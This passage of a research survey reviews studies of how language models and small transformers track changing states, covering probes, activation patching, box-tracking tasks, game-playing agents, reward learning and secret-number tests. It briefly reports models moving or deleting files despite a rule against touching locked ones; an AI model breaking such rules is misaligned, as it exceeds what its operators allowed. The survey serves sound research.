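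### Applying the map to a new task

A network that uses a map for one task may not use it when learning another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training networks further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state. In the Othello version, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained on 100 examples. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect consistency), a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, and one with no previous training scored 0.71.

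The trained network tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained it to output the board itself, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

They found a similar gap in physics. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it to predict gravitational force and used software to find a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The software instead found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, such as one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, which could make the force hard to predict, but the training data included two correct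 forces from each test system, and a simple method given the true state did recover Newton's law.

These results show that excellent prediction doesn't ensure that a network will apply the right structure to a new problem, but the structure may still be present. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal moves, yet its hidden states distinguish nearly all the intersections. Further training on a few examples may pick up the coarse grouping more readily than the fine distinctions. The test also changes the network's weights, whereas an agent usually has to apply what it knows during a run without further training.

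All these networks had unusually favourable conditions for learning a map. Each learned a closed world whose rules never changed, and at every step the state affected which tokens could come next. The random-walk taxi network trained on about 4.7 billion tokens, all describing routes through Manhattan. In ordinary text, the place where someone left a key may affect a single word many pages later, or none at all. A language model therefore gets much weaker training in tracking such facts, and it has to represent them in the same hidden states as everything else in the text. The experiments show that a transformer trained only to predict tokens can form and use an accurate map, but they don't establish that a language model forms such a map of the files or orders that an agent works on.

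## How pretrained language models work out what changed

Language models trained on ordinary text and code seem to track changes differently from the taxi network. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a running record of the contents of each of several boxes and did not find one. The models studied gathered the relevant events all at once, and only after a question named a box. This makes them more like Carl than Bea, although Carl goes through his list in order.

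The boxes come from a task that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then up to twelve operations, each of which puts an object into a box, removes one, or moves one between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If box 1 starts with a peach, and someone then puts a watch into it and moves an apple there from box 0, the model should name all three. When no operation affects a box, the model can copy the answer from the opening list, as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out. Only boxes whose contents change therefore test whether the model can track anything.

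### Before and after the question

Tang and colleagues studied three open models from 2023 and 2024 (Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B) and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. If a model keeps a table like Bea's, its hidden states at the end of the text should encode the contents of every box. If it works like Carl, they should encode only the contents of the box the question is about.

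The researchers trained 100 probes, one for each possible object, to predict which of the seven boxes held the object or that none did. A second set of 100 probes predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. Both sets used the hidden states at the last word of the question, "the". For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. A third set of probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the model had stored the objects but had not sorted them by box.

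These percentages exaggerate the contrast. Picking one of eight answers is harder than answering yes or no, and since most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box, a probe that always answered "no" would score well too. It is more informative to ask how many of the objects in a box the probe found, and how many of the objects it placed there really were there. The results for CodeLlama were:

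| Where the probe read the contents of a box | Accuracy | Share of the box's objects found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| At the box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| At the last word of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The contents of the box thus become much easier to read within the last few words of the question. The first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers trained those probes only on the top layer, and a running record that later tokens could use would have to be in a lower one. Another test partly fills this gap. The researchers trained probes at the box numbers to report the status of every object and box mentioned so far, and these probes did hardly better than guessing.

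*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) reports a result that is also consistent with this, in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B (2024). The model was given stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. After each sentence, a linear probe was applied to the hidden states at a middle layer. It located the objects correctly only 42% of the time.

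Liu also shows why a more powerful probe would not settle the question. He built a decoder that read the hidden states sentence by sentence, carried its own estimates forward, and applied the rule that an object goes wherever its holder goes. It located objects with 98.1% accuracy, but it reached 98.5% when he gave it only the input vectors for each sentence's words, before Qwen had processed them. The decoder was doing the tracking itself, so its accuracy doesn't show whether Qwen was doing it too.

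Tang's models were also not very good at the task in the form used for probing. With no worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama gave the complete contents of a changed box in at most 23% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 26% to 56%, depending on the number of operations. This was partly because the prompt ended with "contains the", which can't be completed to say that the box is empty. With two worked examples, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose to between 57% and 91%. The probing results may therefore partly reflect a failure to interpret the task correctly.

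### All the operations at once

A model that waits for the question could still apply the operations in order. At the last word, a lower layer might work out what box 1 held after the first operation, a higher layer what it held after the second, and so on. If so, a probe should be able to read the box's earlier contents at lower layers than its final contents.

Tang and colleagues tested this using only questions that the model had answered correctly. In both CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 70B, probes could read the earlier contents at about the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately. This would be expected if the model never computes the earlier contents, because they partly overlap with the final ones and a probe can partly recover them from that overlap. The researchers conclude that the models process the operations in parallel.

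This uses fewer layers, and it works for many questions because the order in which two objects are added to a box doesn't affect its final contents. But order does matter when someone removes an object and later puts it back.

### How a model finds an answer it could not foresee

A model that answers this way has to store the events so that it can retrieve them when a question comes later. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) showed in detail how a model can do this. They tested Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B on short stories. For example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

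The network numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks by order of appearance. At the word "coffee", its hidden states contain the drink's number and an address made up of the numbers of Carla and her container. When the question mentions Carla and the container, copies of their numbers reach the question's last token and act as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's number, "second". Another look-up uses this number to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each look-up a lookback.

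They confirmed this with activation patching. They gave Llama 3 70B another story, with the characters and containers in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the last token's hidden states from this story into the run on the original one. When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". That is wrong for both stories, but beer is the first drink in the original, so the hidden states at these layers must have held the drink's position in the order, not its name. When they did it beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had already retrieved the word.

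A model processes each story before the question appears. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours the method for this reason, because labelling each fact so that it can be found later is more efficient than preparing an answer to every possible question. However, no one refills a container in these stories, so they show how a model retrieves a fact but not how it handles a change.

Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles an added object in much the same way. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compute their own queries, keys and values and can therefore attend to different things. Early heads link the watch to box 1, later ones pass on its position in the text, and the last ones copy the word at that position. For an object from the opening list, the model uses many of the same heads at the end of this process but mostly different heads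 to link the object to its box. When the researchers swapped the two groups of linking heads, each largely worked in place of the other.

CodeLlama therefore processes putting a watch into box 1 much like another entry in the opening list, without revising any earlier entry. It also combined the entries poorly. When a box held both original and added objects, it usually named only one group, and it got the complete contents right only about 19% of the time.

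### A removal that applies to every box

Removing an object is harder to handle for a model that looks things up in earlier text, because the sentence placing the object in the box is still there and something has to stop the model from using it.

The researchers compared the score CodeLlama gave an object as the next word with and without a sentence that removed the object from a box. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell behind the others. Surprisingly, this also happened, though more weakly, when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question was not about.

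In the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect that the jar had left box 2 at both the word "jar" and the number "2". When the researchers erased this information at "jar", the model named the jar again, but erasing it at "2" had no such effect. The mark that affects the answer therefore applies to the jar itself, not to the jar in box 2. When an object moves, the model marks it as removed in the same way and adds an entry for its new box.

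The original task could not expose this flaw because it contains only one of each object. Once the jar is removed from box 2, it can't be in any other box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text in which a mark on the object should lead to a wrong answer, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and the share of those failures in which erasing the mark at a single layer brought it back.

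| What the text describes | Left out, CodeLlama 13B | Left out, Llama 3.1 70B | Brought back, 13B | Brought back, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in box 3. Someone removes the hat from box 0. What is in box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill. Someone removes the pill from box 0. What is in box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Someone removes the peach from box 1, then puts it in box 0. What is in box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

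The second row is the cleanest test. The instruction in the first row makes no sense as written, so a reader might reasonably assume that the writer meant box 3. The two-pill instruction in the second row doesn't have this problem, yet the larger model still treated the wrong pill as lost in more than a quarter of cases.

The third row limits how far the account applies to larger models. If a mark on the peach always outweighed a later sentence that puts the peach somewhere, Llama 3.1 70B should have failed often, but it almost never did. It must have some way of letting the later event override the mark, but the experiments don't identify it. The 50% repair rate for this model is based on only about three failures. In CodeLlama, erasing the mark seldom helped here, probably because the model also has to work out which of the two events came later.

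The repairs show that the mark causes many of the errors, but not all. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the layer that worked best in each case. It remains unknown how the mark later lowers the object's score. The effect isn't limited to models trained on code. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B also gave lower scores to objects removed from other boxes, although Llama 2 7B did not.

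For example, suppose a project has a file called config.yaml in its staging folder and another in its production folder. An agent deletes the staging copy. Some steps later, without listing the folders, it considers which files production contains. If it treats config.yaml as deleted from both folders, it may conclude that production has no such file, write a new one, and overwrite settings that worked. An agent that listed the folder first would see the file, and a model that reasons in writing might notice that the two paths differ.

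### A swap that waits for the question

A sentence that describes an addition or removal names the object involved, but a sentence that describes a swap may name only the boxes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses texts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and someone then swaps the items in R and S. The model has to predict what is in box R after the swap.

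A model could respond to the swap by storing a new arrangement, with the sock in R and the rabbit in S. Or it could leave the original entries alone and redirect the question. If we number the boxes in their original order, then after a swap of boxes i and j, a question about box k calls for the object first listed under number ρ(k), where

ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other box.

A question about R then leads to the entry for S, where the model finds the sock.

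The evidence favours redirection. Activation patching in Gemma 2 9B showed that information about the sock reaches the answer directly from the sentence that first mentions the sock. If the model had stored a new arrangement, this information should have passed through the updated box instead. Replacing the hidden states at the full stop after the swap with those from a different story affected only the answer about one box, whereas a complete new arrangement stored there should have affected the answers about all three. Replacing the hidden states at the end of the question had a stronger effect, and on all three answers. So the model records something about the swap while reading, but mostly works out the consequences when it answers.

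A small part of the network is enough to do this. Oh and Demberg kept the outputs of 38 of Gemma 2 9B's 672 attention heads and replaced those of all the others with averages. The model still picked the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the complete network. With random sets of 38 heads it scored 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. The other models gave similar results:

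| Model | Heads kept | Complete network | Chosen heads only | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% | 38% |

One group of these heads seems to find the right entry by matching numbers, as in the lookback mechanism. When the researchers changed the number that Gemma 2 9B uses to look up the entry, the heads' attention switched to the entry that matched the new number in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change of the same size. Most of this effect disappeared when they also changed the numbers on the original entry to match. It did not disappear in the two Llama models, so the details differ between model families even if the general strategy is the same.

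Most of these texts contain a single swap. The pattern held with five boxes and an additional swap meant as a distraction, but Oh and Demberg leave the general case of several swaps to future work. Texts with several swaps would be a much harder test of redirection. Suppose R and S trade contents first, and then S and T do. To find what is in T, the model has to start with the latest swap, which leads from T to S, and then use the earlier one, which leads from S to R, the box that originally held the rabbit. If it took the swaps in the order of the text, it would end up at the sock. Each additional relevant swap adds a step, and without written reasoning the model has to complete every step within a limited number of layers.

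### Stronger models and written reasoning

Looking back can work very well when the text states the answer somewhere. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested models and people on short stories about someone tidying a room. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level of difficulty. People who had to type where an object ended up were right 87% of the time for the simplest stories and 65% for the hardest ones they saw, with at most 40 seconds to read each story. Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not guessing from where objects are usually kept.

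This doesn't conflict with the findings about the boxes. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is always the place named in the last sentence in which the object is moved. A model that can find this sentence doesn't need to keep a running record of where the object is. The researchers note that answers alone can't show which method a model uses.

Models also differ in how many updates they can combine. According to *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 8B got much worse as soon as the answer depended on two successive updates. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B maintained their performance over more updates, especially when they wrote out their reasoning.

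Models that look back for a value have trouble when the text never states the result of a change, as with the toggled locks in the file system that Mouseli and Moayedi built. They asked Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that can answer with or without reasoning, whether a given file was locked, and measured how often it rated a locked file as more likely to be locked than an unlocked one. Guessing would score 50%. Without reasoning, the model scored 99% when the lock hadn't been toggled since the text last stated its setting. After an odd number of toggles, which leaves the lock in the opposite setting, it scored 28%. It had evidently used the last stated setting, which was now wrong.

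When the model wrote out its reasoning, its score after toggles rose to 77%. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 56% with and without reasoning, but reasoning made it less likely to break the rule against touching locked files. The share of its attempts to move or delete a file that broke this rule fell from 15% to between 3% and 5%. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 23% to about 2%. The models must therefore have used more of the history when they reasoned than their one-word answers about the lock would suggest.

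Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B had trouble keeping events separate. In one test, a toggle had just locked a file, and the model still moved it in 26 of 75 cases. Labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", reduced this to 13, although the labels did not reveal whether any file was locked. The labels had no clear effect when the model answered without reasoning, as we would expect if it was not going through the events one by one.

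Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it breaks the task into short stretches, so that a mark made in one sentence has to last only until the next written step, but they did not test this. Their experiments describe how fairly small or older models answer immediately, which the strongest agents of late 2026 seldom have to do. Such an agent may still make the same kind of error within a single step, for instance when it assumes something about a file without thinking about it.

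### Why the taxi network keeps a running position

The taxi network is also a transformer, but it relies mainly on its own earlier estimates of the taxi's position. Beckmann and colleagues found that it depends on them more as a ride gets longer. Without those estimates, a readout of the current intersection was still right 69% of the time after two to four moves, but only 14% after 43 to 60.

The training tasks may explain the difference. The taxi network needed the taxi's position to predict every move, and it could not look the position up because a ride never names the intersections along the way. A story about boxes names every object, and a model gains little by updating all seven boxes after each sentence, since a later question may concern only one box or none.

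Two comparisons support this explanation. Two taxi networks had the same size and design, but only the one trained on random walks formed an accurate map, so the design alone can't explain the result. Models of the kind used for language can also learn other methods, such as the pairing that Li and colleagues found in models trained on rearrangements. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models didn't learn anything similar because box stories name the objects, which makes them easy to retrieve directly.

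This remains a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in model size, training length and the kind of change involved. A more direct test would train two copies of one language model on the same box stories, asking one copy about every box after each operation and the other about a single box at the end. If the explanation is right, only the first copy should form a running record.

Agents face both conditions. A directory listing or test result shows the current value, so looking back is usually enough. But the next action can also depend on a change that no output shows, and reinforcement learning on long tasks penalises an agent for missing it. This could favour keeping a running state more than training on ordinary text does. It could just as well teach the agent to write the state down or run the command that displays it.

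## Whether agents act on the states they represent

An agent can have the right information about its situation and still act as if it did not. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, moved through a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The paper describes three cases in which the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the wall was there. But the researchers asked in a separate query, so the model may not have worked out the answer while choosing its move.

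Probing an agent's hidden states just before it acts can show whether they contain the information, but finding out whether its choice depends on that information requires changing those states.

### Guessing what an opponent will do

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares what probes could read from models with what the models answered in three games. In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time. The model can see the payoffs and all past moves, but not the opponent's strategy. In a simplified poker game, it can't see the other players' cards. In The Chameleon, players give one-word clues to a secret word, and one player, the chameleon, has to blend in without knowing the word. The models were Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen3 32B (2025) and gpt-oss 20B, and the prompts asked for an action with no explanation.

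Linear probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, an opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). The models' answers were sometimes barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The exception was the secret word, which the models named more accurately than the researchers could read it from the hidden states. Sobotka's group had no trained probe for this fact and instead compared the hidden states with the model's own vectors for the candidate words. This method is cruder, which may explain the exception.

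The comparison also favours the probes, because they trained on many games with the correct answers and the models got no such feedback. A probe might compute the answer itself from the past moves, since the hidden states also encode those. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor directly on the payoffs and moves, using Llama 3.1 70B's matrix games. It came close to the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or at telling which of two announced types the opponent was.

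In the problem of types, an opponent's playing A is evidence for type 1 only if type 1 plays A more often than type 2. The answer therefore depends on the past moves multiplied by the announced probabilities, which a linear predictor can't compute because it can only add up its inputs. The probe did well above chance, so the model must have done the multiplication, or something equivalent. The researchers did not run this control for poker, where the probe may have learned from its training games how these particular opponents bet.

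The decoded beliefs became less reliable as a game went on. If type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time, Bayes' rule says that every A should multiply the odds in favour of type 2 by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. Sobotka's group measured the correlation between the actual changes in the decoded beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule requires. It fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. In Llama the updates were about the right size at first but became too small as the model reacted less and less to new evidence.

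GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all the tests. Their updates also got worse over the rounds, but more slowly.

### Legal moves and the facts behind them

In those games the hidden fact stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, whereas a planner's actions change the state. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Gemma 2 9B (2024) to write complete plans for two classic puzzles. In Blocksworld a robot arm restacks blocks, and in Logistics an aeroplane carries packages between cities. In the main version, each training example gave the goal, the starting state and a list of actions, so the model had to infer every later state.

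The researchers stopped a plan partway, added each possible next action in turn, and trained probes on the hidden states at that action. From the middle layers upwards, the probes separated legal from illegal actions almost perfectly. Probes for facts about the state gave mixed results. They detected whether the arm was empty, but did not reliably identify which block was on which. In Logistics, they scored lowest on which package was at which location. Such relations are false for most pairs of objects, so there are few positive examples for training a probe, and the low scores may partly reflect the method.

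These results are consistent if the model works out some facts only when an action makes them relevant. Taking block 1 off block 2 is legal only if block 1 is on block 2. To tell legal from illegal moves reliably, the model must have that fact available when it reads the move, even if its hidden states don't encode this relation for every pair of blocks. This would resemble how models seem to answer questions about boxes, where they collect the relevant events once the question names a box.

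Emami and colleagues also checked whether the model's output reflected what the probes could read. They counted how often it gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one:

| Plans used in training | Blocksworld: goal reached | Blocksworld: legal moves ranked first | Logistics: goal reached | Logistics: legal moves ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 97% | 80% | 100% | 82% |
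| Random legal moves that never return to an earlier state | 99% | 36% | 100% | 33% |
| Efficient plans from a planning program | 100% | 9% | 99% | 4% |

The model's training plans contained only useful moves, so training did not teach it to give a legal but pointless move more probability than an impossible one. The bottom row therefore does not mean that the model mistook legal moves for illegal ones, and output probabilities are a poor test of whether such a model represents the rules.

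Representing the rules also isn't enough for planning. When Emami's group increased the number of blocks from at most five to six, the model trained on random moves still wrote plans with only legal moves 72% of the time, but none of its plans reached the goal. The other two models reached the goal in 53% and 59% of cases. The probe for legal moves still worked well for all three. The group did not alter the hidden states, so their experiments can't show whether the model used the information about legal moves to write its plans.

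### Changing the belief to see whether the action changes

In the matrix games, one can calculate which action a player should choose given its belief about the opponent. Suppose A yields 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B yields 3 and 5 respectively. If the probe gives a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, then A yields an average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 and B yields an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6, so the player should choose A.

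Sobotka's group found that choosing in this way from the decoded beliefs would earn a higher payoff than the models' own play in about 95% of games. This figure includes very small gains, because the models' play gave a probability to each of two actions, and any chance of picking the worse one lowered the expected payoff. The average payoffs are more informative. Llama 3.1 70B's average was 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

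The models played badly although their hidden states contained enough information to play well, but this doesn't establish that they failed to use their beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew every payoff at random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A player needs no belief about the opponent in those games, so a bad choice must have another cause. One cause the researchers identified was Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. It still favoured A when the researchers changed the order of the options.

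A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, did much better without written reasoning. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

Agents can also play well when probes have trouble reading their beliefs. The probes were worst at identifying the opponent's type when the two types differed only in their payoffs, but Llama still chose the best action 94% of the time. It may have relied directly on the opponent's past moves.

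To test causation, the researchers edited the model's hidden states along the probe's direction to push it towards a different belief about the opponent, then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true. In the matrix games this happened in about 70% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The rate was about 50% for gpt-oss in poker, and the edits worked no better than chance in The Chameleon, where the readout was already poor. The matrix games therefore give some evidence that the represented belief affects the action, but the effect is weak compared with the taxi network, where edits to the position produced the intended turn 93% of the time.

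An edit may have little or no effect for several reasons. The direction that best predicts a fact may not be the one that later layers use, and the network may also hold the same information in places the edit doesn't change.

Edits also had little effect on gpt-oss-20b in the grid. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the hidden states of the last twelve reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. The researchers made these edits where a probe could read how firmly the model had decided, not where it could read the position on the grid, so the weak effects are little evidence about whether the model used its position.

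Changing the model's written reasoning was much more effective. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move from that decision, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the current position. An agent that reasons in writing can thus follow its written conclusion even when that conclusion doesn't fit the current grid.

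The model's preferred move also changed often during reasoning, but seldom because the model had corrected a fact. Only 14 of the 682 changes came with a change, from wrong to right or the reverse, in any of its answers about six facts of the current state.

Reasoning seemed to bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs. The researchers' measure of the mismatch fell from 0.467 to 0.268, although the exact position became harder to decode. But this measure depends on an estimate of what the agent values, and that estimate predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among the four moves would predict 25%.

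### Which hidden states reward teaches

Reinforcement learning might close such gaps, because an agent that ignores the state should get less reward. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether reward alone makes an agent represent a hidden state. The agents were small recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from one token to the next. They received a sequence of symbols, usually 0s and 1s, that moved a hidden counter from state to state. At each step, the agent had a 50% chance to choose the symbol, and otherwise the environment picked one at random. The agent got a reward only at the end, if the counter had stopped in an accepted state.

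When Allchin trained such networks directly on the true states, they tracked them perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. Any failure under reward is therefore a failure of learning. One set of tasks treated the symbols as a binary number and rewarded the agent if the final number was divisible by k. The table shows the results for PPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning:

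| k | Success, as a share of the best possible | State recovered, as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The reference network also trained on the true state. Divisibility by 2 depends only on the last digit, but for the other values of k the agent has to keep a running remainder. A2C, a weaker method, learned the remainder for k = 3 when it had five times as much training. With the same extra training, it never learned to track whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. Its success on that task stayed at the level of random play, and the probe did not detect the state.

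Allchin found that a counter is usually hard to learn if no symbol merges two different states. After a toggle, for example, a locked file and an unlocked one are still in different states. An instruction that sets the file to "locked" merges the two states, so earlier events no longer matter. In 153 new, randomly generated tasks, PPO failed to teach the state in 86 of the 103 without merging, compared with 20 of the 50 with it. A task counted as a failure if the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

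The likely reason is that the final reward contains very little information about early actions. Suppose the environment may toggle a lock at random, with even odds, after the agent has acted. The file is then equally likely to end up locked or unlocked whatever the agent did. For an agent that has not yet learned to react to later symbols, Allchin proves that the learning signal from an action with s steps still to come is at most proportional to

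(c + (1 − c)σ)^s,

where c is the chance that the agent controls a step and σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For a toggle like this σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 the factor falls below a thousandth after ten steps.

The agent rarely earned high reward when the probe failed to read the state, reaching at least 85% of the best possible success rate in only two of 106 such tasks. In one task, the agent performed poorly even though the probe could read the state well. It had to make the sequence end in 1000 and achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate.

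On a similar task, with the ending 101, Allchin edited the represented state in five networks that differed only in their random seeds. In three of them, the edit produced the action change that the new state required more often than a random edit did, up to 47% of the time. In the other two, it did so no more often than a random edit. So networks with the same design and training can differ in how much their actions depend on a state that a probe can read.

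Most everyday workflows may be easier than these counters. Allchin derived simple state machines from seven real process logs, including loan applications and hospital records. The agents learned all seven machines, all of which had merging events. The machine that checks the last digit of a product barcode had no merging events, and the agent's hidden states showed no sign of the machine's state.

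The language-model part of the study is only a feasibility check. It used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, which acted without written reasoning. Before any training on the task, a probe could read part of the state after 8 symbols, with an accuracy of 0.61 on the k = 5 counter, where chance is 0.20. After 24 symbols, the probe was near chance. Direct training on the true state also worked much less well at 24 symbols. At that length, models with 14 billion parameters did no better than models with 1.5 billion on counters with k ≥ 3.

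With reinforcement learning on the k = 7 counter, five of six runs of the 3-billion-parameter model came close to the best possible reward. Four of them then collapsed to below random play, and the fifth fell back to its earlier level. In the two collapsed models that Allchin probed, the state was still readable from the hidden states, so training can ruin an agent's choices without removing its representation of the state. These runs can't show that reward taught the model the state, because much of it was there from the start.

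### Correct diagnoses and costly orders

Newer models can also diagnose a problem correctly but respond badly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affected costs. Each week the model read a dashboard of noisy signals, explained its view in writing and placed an order.

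All four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed greatly. On the researchers' scale, 0 is the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs of a problem, and 1 is the cost of a program that does exact Bayesian inference on the same dashboard. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23. In the scenarios with long disruptions, the models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem. Some of these shortages were probably hard to avoid, because the problems the models noticed tended to be severe.

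Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models can work out the state but act on it poorly. Their evidence is weaker than the detection rates suggest, because those rates do not count false alarms. A model that named every problem every week would get a perfect score. The two models with the highest costs were also the quickest to name problems, and false alarms could explain both. This explanation is less likely for Claude Sonnet 5, because about nine in ten of its expensive air shipments coincided with a real disruption in the scenarios where it did worse than the simple rule. The Bayesian program also had the simulation's exact probabilities, whereas the models had only a description in words.

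An agent can also identify a problem without fully updating its picture of the state. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at the port. Six weeks later, after two weeks with no stock, it ordered nothing because it already had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. The researchers count this as a failure to act on a correct belief, but it could equally be an incomplete state update, in which the model recorded the congestion but did not revise when it expected its shipments to arrive.

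## Tests of whether models keep a state they have not written down

In most of the experiments so far, the text settled the facts that the model had to track, so a model without a running state could still work them out from it. Researchers can remove this option by asking a model to choose a secret, such as a number or a word, and then questioning it about the choice, which never appears in the text. Most models fail these tests when they have nowhere private to write. But the failures concern a free choice that the model never recorded, and agents with private notes can often keep such a choice.

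Ordinary memory tests don't isolate whether a model keeps a state it has not written down. In the n-back task, people see items one at a time and say whether each matches the one n places earlier. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that a language model taking this test can look back at all the earlier items because they are in its context.

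### Why a secret choice leaves no trace

Suppose a user tells a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The model reads the same prompt and writes the same reply in every run. The network computes its hidden states from that text, so they are also the same, apart from rounding. They can't contain option 3 in one run and option 8 in another. If the model later names different options in different runs, the difference arose when the program sampled the tokens of the answer.

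Shkolnikov (2026) makes this argument in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* and tests it on two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. After "DONE", the models' answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, which shows that they could keep a secret choice when it was written in the text.

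The argument still allows some unwritten choices. The hidden states might encode the same option in every run, or one that depends on the exact wording of the prompt. The model could then recompute that option at each turn and never contradict itself. The taxi network does something similar when it computes an intersection that never appears in its text.

### Ten answers that should add up to one

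Huang's group asked models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a reply saying that the model had thought of one, they asked a question such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They asked about each number in 200 separate runs.

A player who really chooses a number and answers honestly says yes to exactly one of the ten questions. If the player chooses 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the rest, the chance of a yes is 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 3 and 0 for the others. Whatever the player's preferences, the ten chances add up to one:

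P(yes | 1) + P(yes | 2) + … + P(yes | 10) = 1.

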